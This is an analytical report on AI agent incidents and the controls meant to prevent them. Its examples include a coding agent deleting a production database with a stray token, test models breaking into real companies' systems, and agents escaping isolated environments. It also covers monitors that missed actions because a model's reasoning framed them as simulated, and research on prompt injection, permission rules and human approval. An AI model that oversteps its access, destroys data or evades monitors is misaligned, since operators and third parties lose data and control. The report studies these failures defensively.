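The narrower tokens might not have helped, because they limit where a program can act more than what it can do there. According to Railway's *Public API* documentation, the narrowest ordinary kind, a project token, is valid for a single environment, such as production. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a Railway customer, 0xsikipon, reported that such a token can delete a volume but not rename one. If that was true in April, PocketOS could have chosen the narrowest token for managing its production domains and still lost the database. Crane was right that PocketOS couldn't get a token for domains only, though wrong that no token could be limited by environment.

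Blocking web addresses would also have been a coarse control. Railway's API receives every request at one address, and the body of each request specifies the operation. An allow-list that lets through requests to change domains also lets through requests to delete volumes, unless the software that enforces the list reads the request body.

### Staging and production

Developers keep a staging environment so that they can make mistakes without doing harm, which works only if nothing in staging can change production. PocketOS had separate staging and production environments, but the account token worked in both.

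Asked for an explanation afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. Code that Railway published earlier suggests how the guess could have gone wrong. In Abdelwahab's examples in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, a volume has one ID but can have a separate instance in each environment, and the function behind the dashboard requires both the volume and the environment. The agent's request contained only the volume's ID. The agent may therefore have picked the right volume and misjudged how far the deletion would reach, or it may have had the ID of a production volume. Neither Crane's account nor Railway's establishes which happened.

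A company can test the separation between staging and production before it lets an agent work in staging. A developer collects every credential the agent could read there and tries each one on a harmless lookup in production, such as the name of a service. If any lookup succeeds, the agent could reach production from staging. At PocketOS, this test would have found the token if the developer had searched all the files the agent could open, not just those for its task.

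Separate accounts with the hosting company are safer than separate environments within one account, because even the broadest token for the staging account can't reach production. They also mean handling two bills and maintaining two sets of users, which may be why small companies do without separate accounts.

### A delay that the API skipped

Railway's dashboard already had good protection against accidental deletion. When someone deleted a volume there, the software checked that the person was an administrator and asked for two-factor authentication if the account had it switched on. It then scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the administrators, who could cancel it. The data stayed on the disk until then.

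The API's `volumeDelete` operation deleted volumes without this wait. *Postgres volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes an earlier case on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A customer whose database had two conflicting volumes used the same API call to delete one, but picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately", as the documentation stated. When Crane reported his own loss, Cooper answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", although his support staff had already told the earlier customer that it was.

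In this earlier case, a person made an ordinary mistake, so the missing delay endangered everyone who used the API. Agents increase the danger because they call APIs often and quickly.

Besides a delay, Crane wanted confirmation, either by making the caller type the volume's name or by having a person approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name as easily as an ID. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on Brian Lovin's website, a commenter called andy81 predicts that agents will "happily automate away" such prompts and argues for limiting permissions instead. A message to someone's phone is harder for an agent to answer, but it also stops every legitimate script that deletes temporary storage at night.

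A delay lets those scripts keep working. Nobody has to be awake when the request arrives, and Railway pays only for two more days of storage. But the delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. PocketOS noticed within minutes because its service had stopped working, but a company that lost a rarely opened archive on a Friday afternoon might not find out until Monday, after the 48 hours had passed.

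A delay like this can make only some actions recoverable. A hosting provider can delay a deletion and a bank can delay a payment, but no delay could have helped the companies in the Drift theft once the thieves had copied their records.

### Backups stored with the data

Railway attached a volume's backups to the volume. Before the incident, its documentation listed "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among its caveats, a warning Crane calls buried. At least one customer, tlonny, had found it and worried in a Railway forum thread, *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too. Another user replied that protecting them didn't seem possible.

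Backups of this kind let a volume's owner return it to an earlier state after a bad update damages the data, but they don't help if the volume itself is lost.

PocketOS recovered its data from copies that Crane didn't know he could count on. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case of fire or hardware failure, and that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He doesn't say which copy his colleagues restored. Planning around the disaster backups would have been unwise anyway. Crane's post had millions of views, but when antjanlaban asked for any copy from Railway's infrastructure, the employee who answered described the deletion as permanent and didn't mention the disaster backups.

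Railway now tells customers to make their own copies. Its guide *Back Up and Restore Postgres* explains how to export a database every night and store the export elsewhere, and recommends restoring one regularly to measure how long it takes. With a nightly export, PocketOS would have lost at most a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing. At Railway's storage price of $0.015 per gigabyte a month, keeping 30 nightly exports of 20 gigabytes each would cost $9 a month, plus the charge for uploading them. But the guide's example stores the exports at Railway, where an account token might reach them too. Storing them with another company, under a credential that can add files but not delete them, would be safer.

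### Rules the agent had been given

PocketOS had written safety rules for the project, and Cursor's system prompt contained others. After the deletion, the agent quoted two of these rules, which were never to guess and never to run destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is the program developers use to track changes to code.

A reasonable employee would see that the rule about git also covers worse actions of the same kind, and the agent drew that conclusion itself when Crane asked. But because the rule is about git commands, a model could treat deleting a volume through a web request differently. The agent also broke the rule against guessing, which doesn't have that ambiguity.

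The agent's reply, which many headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of why it acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that models produce text from patterns in their training and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic. Crane had asked the agent why it deleted the database, and an apology listing broken rules was a likely answer whatever had happened inside the model during the deletion. His conclusion doesn't depend on the reply. He writes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits belong in the API and the token.

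Cursor also advertised software guardrails that can stop commands likely to damage production. It is unclear why they didn't stop this one. Such a command is hard for a filter to catch because the agent used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, and the dangerous part was one word in the text it sent. Requiring approval for every `curl` command would have caught it, but would also have held up many harmless commands.

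### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on 1 May, describes this as protection against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Abdelwahab's post also presents several features made for agents, some of which Railway offered before the deletion.

| Measure | Whose mistakes it covers |
|---|---|
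| 48-hour delay on volume deletions through the API | Any caller's |
| Delayed deletion of the attached backups | Any caller's |
| Clearer choice of token scope (promised) | Those of any program with a token |
| MCP server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens | Those of agents that connect through it |
| Railway's own agent, which prepares changes for review | That agent's |
| Written instructions that teach agents how Railway works | Those of agents that load them |

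The delay would have turned the PocketOS disaster into a short outage that the company could have ended by clicking a link in an email. The measures for agents would not have prevented the deletion by themselves, because Cursor's agent had a command line and a token and didn't need Railway's tools. The MCP server's predefined tools limit what an agent can do through that server, but not what it can do with an old token on the same disk. According to Railway's documentation, an account token lets its holder do anything the account's owner can. Abdelwahab's claim that the predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

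Reviewing changes before they take effect has proved useful, though. In May, a customer posted that Railway's agent had wiped a production database while investigating a crash (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). The agent had proposed removing the volume and creating a new one, but the screenshots showed that the changes had only been prepared and then discarded, so according to Railway the removal never happened.

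The delay does not apply when a customer wipes a Railway volume, which empties it without deleting it. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help with a replaced volume in *Production Data Loss* and was told that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours but that there was "no path forward" for a wiped one. The backup guide gives the same warning about a wiped volume's backups.

It can also confuse callers. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, described seeing deleted volumes still on the list, thinking the deletion had failed and repeating the command. That did no harm, but an agent in the same position might look for another way to get rid of the data, such as wiping it. The API should therefore confirm that the deletion is scheduled and give the time, so that the caller has no reason to try again.

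### How to divide the responsibility

Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a fully permissioned token to call a legacy endpoint, which puts most of the fault on the customer's side. In Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, argues that the agent merely guessed wrong and that the real question is why anyone gave it production credentials without a circuit breaker.

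Of the companies involved, PocketOS could have prevented the deletion most easily. It chose to keep the token on a computer where an agent was working, and it had no recent copy of its database outside Railway. Crane answered his critics by comparing himself to a driver who paid for airbags that turned out not to exist. The comparison is fair for Cursor's guardrails, if they worked less well than advertised, but less fair for the backups, because Railway had published their limitation, even if it was hard to find.

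Railway was best placed to make the deletion harmless. It had built the deletion delay but left it out of the API, and antjanlaban had told it what could happen as a result. One change by Railway also protected all its customers, who would otherwise each have had to discover the problem themselves. Railway issued powerful, long-lived tokens by default, which made PocketOS's mistake easy to make.

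Cursor handled the command before it left PocketOS's computer, so its maker, Anysphere, had a chance that Railway didn't to hold the command for approval. Crane doesn't make clear whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands, so it is hard to tell how much of this failure was Anysphere's and how much was his.

Anthropic's model deleted something nobody had asked it to delete, when it could have stopped and reported the mismatch. Better training could make this mistake rarer in every product that uses the model. But Anthropic did not control the token or Railway's API, so the mistake could still empty a database when it did happen. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), after the recovery.

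The AI Incident Database lists Anysphere and Anthropic among the system's alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as its deployers. Railway's API appears only in the list of systems involved, and an automatic classifier labeled the AI as the main cause. Anyone using such entries to decide what to fix would overlook the 48-hour delay.

### Replit's deletion nine months earlier

Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that in July 2025 an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The agent then apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

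Much the same fault recurred at PocketOS, where the agent could again reach live data and a written instruction was supposed to stop it from damaging that data. Replit supplied both the agent and the hosting, so it could separate the databases for all its users at once. PocketOS had combined Cursor, Claude and Railway itself, so Replit's fix did not protect it.

A similar incident has happened since. In July, Antipov (2026) reported in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that an agent running the newer Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production environment for a test one and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data. Using a more capable model had not removed the need to keep test and production environments separate.

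Will Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), published the same day, lists other cases, including an agent that reacted to a warning by dropping 87 tables and one that deleted a cloud database together with its snapshots. Madden writes for Prisma, which makes database tools, and argues that these are failures of tools, not of agents. Railway's lack of a delay before deletion supports his argument. But a better database tool would not have removed the token from PocketOS's files, and the agent did not need a database tool to delete the volume.

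## AI tests that reached real companies' systems in 2026

PocketOS had assumed that an agent working in staging couldn't affect production. Anthropic similarly ran safety tests on its models in environments it believed were sealed, and learned months later that the models had used a live internet connection to break into real organisations' systems.

Outbound network access lets a program connect to other machines. Most computers have it by default, so it is easy to forget that it is a permission, and a very broad one for an agent. An agent that has it and can run commands can try to get into any system on the internet, including those with weak passwords or no login. Anthropic's models got into companies' systems largely through basic weaknesses like these.

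### What the models could reach

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September 2026. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic uses them before a release to measure how well a model can hack, so it runs them without the safeguards that block hacking in its public products.

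The models had internet access, although they were supposed to be able to reach only the machines in the exercise and Anthropic had told them in its prompts that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompts also didn't limit where a model could look for the flag.

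The fuller assessment that Anthropic published in September covers seven runs by four models.

| Model | Problem in the exercise | Harm outside it | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target | Gained administrator access to an outside system and read one person's details | It used up its text allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The model couldn't find the flag | Copied user data from a real company and deleted records | It lost access to the company's system |
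| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic is unsure what solution was intended | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into one company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic considers the harm from Opus 4.7 the most serious. The fictional company in the model's exercise had almost the same name as a real one, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of the real company's live data.

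The harm from Mythos 5 could easily have been worse. Fifteen outside systems installed its package in the hour or less before the public registry removed it. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. But one of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter its database.

The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intervened in any of them.

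### How Anthropic found the open connection

Anthropic began reviewing its records only after OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The review started on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. The two organisations it reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

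The first search missed some records. Anthropic did not find the January Opus 4.6 incident until August, when it was assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator that has agreed to investigate. It then searched about 481 million records of tests, training and other work, and found nothing else as serious. The Opus 4.6 run left the exercise by the same route that the internal research model used months later, so at least one opening went unnoticed in between.

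The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 reviewed. If these were spread evenly, someone watching 1,000 of the reviewed runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six. The review may have included runs without an open connection, in which case the rate among runs with one would be higher. Even so, a company that relies on watching its agents could wait a long time to see a problem. Trying to connect to the internet from the right machine would have revealed the fault immediately.

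### The open connection and the decision to continue

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It wrote that the models had been "arguably reasonably" misled because they had read that there was no internet access. In September it withdrew much of that defence and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the models' conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

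The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the results that the model's tools had returned during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time.

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When it added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged this possibility much more often but still acted against outside systems about as often as before. The model stopped publishing the package by its original route only when it was told explicitly that it was connected to the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

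Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's site 69% of the time. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly reading, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

Clear instructions therefore help, but their effect can fade. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was at the end of its context, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. A limit in the original prompt might have worked better than a reminder to a model already following a plan, and Anthropic thinks it would probably have kept the models off the internet. But each of these runs lasted more than a thousand actions, and a firewall's effect doesn't fade over a long run.

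Closing the connection would have prevented all four incidents, however badly the models reasoned, whereas using better models would only have made such incidents less likely. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high because the test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models did harm only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake.

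The model's judgement matters more when a test deliberately gives it internet access. Mythos 5 had such access in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and took a series of unauthorised actions on real systems. The problem also occurs outside hacking tests. Anthropic gave its models ordinary software tasks that they could not finish inside a simulated sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did.

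### Checking the connection before a run

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its security, at one point moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments.

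Anthropic now asks partners that test its unreleased models without the usual safeguards to run them with no internet access by default. The environment may connect only to the model's own API, and partners should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should try to contact an outside machine from inside the environment and confirm that the attempt fails, because the configuration shows only the intended restrictions.

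The tester should also repeat the attempt from every machine the agent can use. The internal research model reached the internet through the machines it was supposed to attack, which had their own connection. A test run only from the model's starting point could have missed that connection.

Anthropic also wants partners to have the model look for a way out of its sandbox before the real test begins. Humans should closely supervise this trial, which should run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

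Testers need to search for credentials separately. Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found in the exercise, much as the agent at PocketOS found its token in a file. Anthropic now wants API keys kept outside the environment. A hacking exercise may need some passwords for the model to find, but the tester can make sure they work only inside the exercise.

A misunderstanding between two companies also suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for deciding whether to allow internet access. An agent should get access only after one named person approves it for that test and records which addresses the agent may contact and when the access ends. Anthropic says that when a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, it and its partner will work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

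It also now wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." The earlier statement turned out to be false, which gave the models a reason to think that the real systems they found were simulated. The new wording is an instruction, so it still applies if someone has left the connection open.

### Stopping a run

After cutting off its target, the early Opus 4.6 model tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another configuration error, this time in Anthropic's own software. The model tried to quit seven more times before the run ended. When Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with a working exit and a promise of no penalty, that model abandoned the task every time within four turns of finding its target gone.

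An agent with an impossible task and no way to quit is more likely to start looking for a solution outside the exercise. Giving it a working way to quit takes little effort, and so does checking that each exercise can be solved, which Anthropic now requires its partners to do. But Mythos 5 showed little tendency to stop, so the operator also needs a way to end a run from outside. Anthropic has built a monitor that checks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

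What such a monitor reads affects what it flags. Anthropic tested a different monitor, which reviews records after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A simple rule that ends the run when any machine in the environment contacts an unapproved address would not be affected by the model's reasoning.

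### Hugging Face and California's lawsuit

Testing the connection beforehand might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that was meant to be isolated by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. The environment could have passed a connection test and still failed to contain them later. To guard against this kind of escape, the operator depends on stronger isolation and on monitoring throughout the run.

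The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It also says that OpenAI, by its own account, learned it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told the company.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google confirmed that its own models had done the same, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

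State officials focused on OpenAI. Fifteen states demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, and Alabama issued a subpoena in August. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking civil penalties.

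California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance and that its safety assurances were deceptive. The complaint alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

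OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

Pusateri is right that the problem is widespread, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. Most of the other companies' incidents came to light after the attack, so they are also weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen. The alleged warning signs would be better evidence, if California can prove that OpenAI had them and failed to act.

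Bonta was still publicly arguing the case on 22 November, in a newsletter quoted by The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). California's claims remain allegations, and it is unclear whether OpenAI had responded in court by early December.

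## Experiments with permission limits and human approval

Researchers can test a control by running the same attack with and without it and counting the results, whereas after an incident people can only argue about which control would have prevented it. They have tested rules that software enforces on an agent's tool calls, and people who approve those calls one at a time. The rules worked well when they fitted the task, but the people missed most of the dangerous actions.

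### One rule and two requests

A policy check compares the name and inputs of each proposed tool call with its rules, and the call then runs, fails or waits for a person. The online shop could use this rule for its refund agent:

```
when the agent proposes refund(order_number, amount):
    order = look up order_number in the shop's database
    if order.customer is not the logged-in customer:  refuse
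    if amount is zero or less, or above $100:         refuse
    otherwise:                                        run

when the agent proposes any other call:               refuse
```

Suppose customer 82 logs in and asks for a refund on order 4417. The agent proposes `refund(4417, 60)`. The check finds that the order belongs to customer 82 and that $60 is within the limit, so the refund runs. She then says she is also collecting a neighbour's refund, and the agent proposes `refund(4420, 60)`. Order 4420 belongs to customer 97, so the check refuses, regardless of what she told the model.

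The customer's identity has to come from the shop's login system, because if the model supplied it, a customer could persuade the agent to use her neighbour's. To let staff decide on refunds above $100, the shop would send them those requests instead of refusing them. The last line covers anything the developers didn't think of, such as a tool that a colleague adds next month.

### Progent: rules that change with the task

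Developers can write the refund agent's rules once because it has only one job. A general assistant may be asked to do anything from summarising emails to booking a flight, so nobody can write rules in advance for every request. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each task and ordinary software to control how the model can change them.

In one Progent example, a user asks an assistant to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the rule-writing model proposes to allow reading emails and posting to Slack. After the assistant looks up the account name, the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection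 telling the assistant to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the assistant to send email, so Progent refuses the call and returns an error. The assistant then posts the summary.

An attacker might try to deceive the rule-writing model instead, since it reads the same emails. Progent therefore compares each new set of rules with the old one. A change is a narrowing if the new rules allow no call that the old ones refused. Progent applies narrowings automatically and requires approval for any other change, which it calls an expansion. A deceived model can still propose an expansion but can't approve it. To tell the two apart, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to look for a call that the new rules allow and the old ones refuse.

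Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks, with GPT-4o both acting as the agent and writing the rules. AgentDojo simulates email, banking, travel and workplace messaging, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Without Progent, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded, but with it only 1.0% did. On the second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as they did without it. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed all the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded.

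Progent needs one extra model call to write the first rules. After each tool call, it needs another to decide whether the rules should change, and sometimes one more to write the change. Users also have to spend time approving updates that expand the agent's permissions, although these were only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo.

Progent helps less when the model is harder to fool. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes testing a check separately from the model's resistance by inserting the malicious call directly, as if the model had already fallen for the attack. This test is more useful before launch because a company may later change the model and keep the same rules.

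Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the assistant towards a different but genuine hotel. The user asked for a hotel booking, so no rule about permitted tools would stop these attacks. Progent also doesn't check what the agent writes to the user.

### CaMeL: tracking where data came from

Progent's rules check the value of an input, such as a recipient's address, but not where the agent found it. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) also tracks each value's source. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in a group chat and send him a message about a meeting.

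CaMeL uses two models. The first receives the user's request but not the chat, and writes the whole plan as a short program that reads the chat, extracts Bob's address, and sends the message. The second reads the chat and returns the address, but has no tools. A separate interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A policy check reads those labels before each tool call.

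An attacker who posts in the chat can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never receives the post. But the post can cause the second model to return the attacker's address as Bob's, and the plan would then send the message meant for Bob to the attacker. CaMeL therefore needs the labels as well as the separation, so that a rule can forbid sending messages to an address from an untrusted source.

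On AgentDojo, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports less favourable results from rerunning CaMeL with newer models. CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but it completed far fewer tasks. When the checks were off, 138 of 141 attempts in one category of attack succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5.

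In two other trials with the checks off, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, which gave the file's author control of the tools again.

*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two attacks succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the assistant quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's text, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. In the other, the assistant made a payment by following instructions in a document, a kind of attack that Debenedetti and colleagues had excluded from the threats CaMeL covers. The forged plumber's invoice in the open banking example poses the same kind of problem. A rule against paying account numbers found in documents would prevent payment of the forged invoice, but also of every genuine invoice from a new supplier.

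Developers also have to rebuild an agent around CaMeL's two models and interpreter, but they can insert Progent between an existing agent and its tools. TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), tracks data with a single ordinary agent. It completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and stopped every attack except one that also involved quoted hotel reviews.

Other successors extend CaMeL to harder settings. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for tasks in Chrome averaged about 51 tool calls and 52 branches, presumably because a plan written in advance has to allow for many things that might appear on the screen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) covers several agents working together. If each agent has its own copy of CaMeL, untrusted text can end up in the instructions that one agent gives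 another. The extended version keeps the labels attached when agents exchange data.

### Where rules fail

The refund rule checks each request on its own, so it doesn't catch repeated refunds. Order 4417 cost $60, but the agent can propose `refund(4417, 60)` ten times and pay out $600. The developers need to add a line that totals earlier refunds on the order and refuses any request that would take the total above the price. The fix is easy, but someone has to notice the problem first. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on correct and complete rules and whose hand-written policies are prone to error.

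When permission rules are written in plain language, software has to work out which tools they cover. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) used a model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a category, the software failed to block 14% of the tools in that category and wrongly blocked 4% of the tools outside it. A company with a few dozen tools would do better to sort them by hand.

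A series of permitted actions can also do harm even if every rule is correct. An agent may have good reason to read the customer list and to send email, but doing both can leak the list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that blocking network connections doesn't help if email has to work. CaMeL can refuse this combination because the email's text would carry a label from the customer list.

Other rules govern the order of events or require something to happen eventually. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team's agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. No check on a single call can enforce that, because leaving a ticket open isn't a call. Their system, CaMeLoT, converts the whole plan into a set of possible states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and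 tries to repair the plan. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) treats checking the plan as a complement to checks on individual calls, since some facts become known only when the agent acts.

Checking in advance also saves work. If the agent needs approval to disconnect a machine, CaMeLoT can reject a plan that lacks the approval step before the plan runs, whereas CaMeL may not block the action until the end of a long investigation. But CaMeLoT simplifies loops to check them, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

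### Agents that choose more access than they need

Even when rules limit what an agent may do, it still chooses among the permitted tools. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent chooses a more powerful tool than it needs. The study used 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. In one task, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can use the normal personnel form, which checks and records the change, or write directly to the database.

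In a test of eleven models, six used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks while they still had an untried narrow one. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 9.7% for GPT-5.2 and 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The narrow tools returned temporary errors at first, which made the models less cautious. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in 5 tasks. It switched to one in 13 tasks after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 tasks after two had failed.

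Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of overly broad tools. It made Qwen2.5-7B much safer on a test of harmful requests, but the model's use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense because the model had learned what to refuse rather than how to do permitted work, such as changing an employee's manager. Training aimed directly at tool choice reduced Qwen3-8B's use of overly broad tools to 27%.

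A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding a label to each tool's description, such as "write, cost 3/10" or "administer, cost 8/10", and running the same tasks on eight models. It also tests an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show why the choice of measure matters.

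| Added to the basic prompt | Broad tool before trying every narrow one | Broad tool at any point | Task completed without a broad tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved the first figure but hardly changed the second. The model tried all three narrow tools, got an error from each and then used a broad one, although retrying any of the narrow tools would have worked. Even with both aids, it used a broad tool in about two out of five tasks.

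Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a broad tool but completed only 19.9% of tasks with the basic prompt. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping and reporting would have been the right response to the credential mismatch at PocketOS, but it is a nuisance when a fault is temporary. Developers could fix this by having ordinary software retry the call.

Both studies used simulated tools and models that their makers have since replaced, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest agents. In these tasks, a developer could have prevented the problem completely by removing the three broad tools, since the agent never needed them. In practice, someone has to establish before launch that the narrow tools are sufficient, and make them reliable enough that nobody feels the need to restore the broad ones.

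### How carefully people approve

Many companies rely on a person to catch whatever the rules miss. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for a long time asked users for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

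If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly careful user accepts 99% of them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

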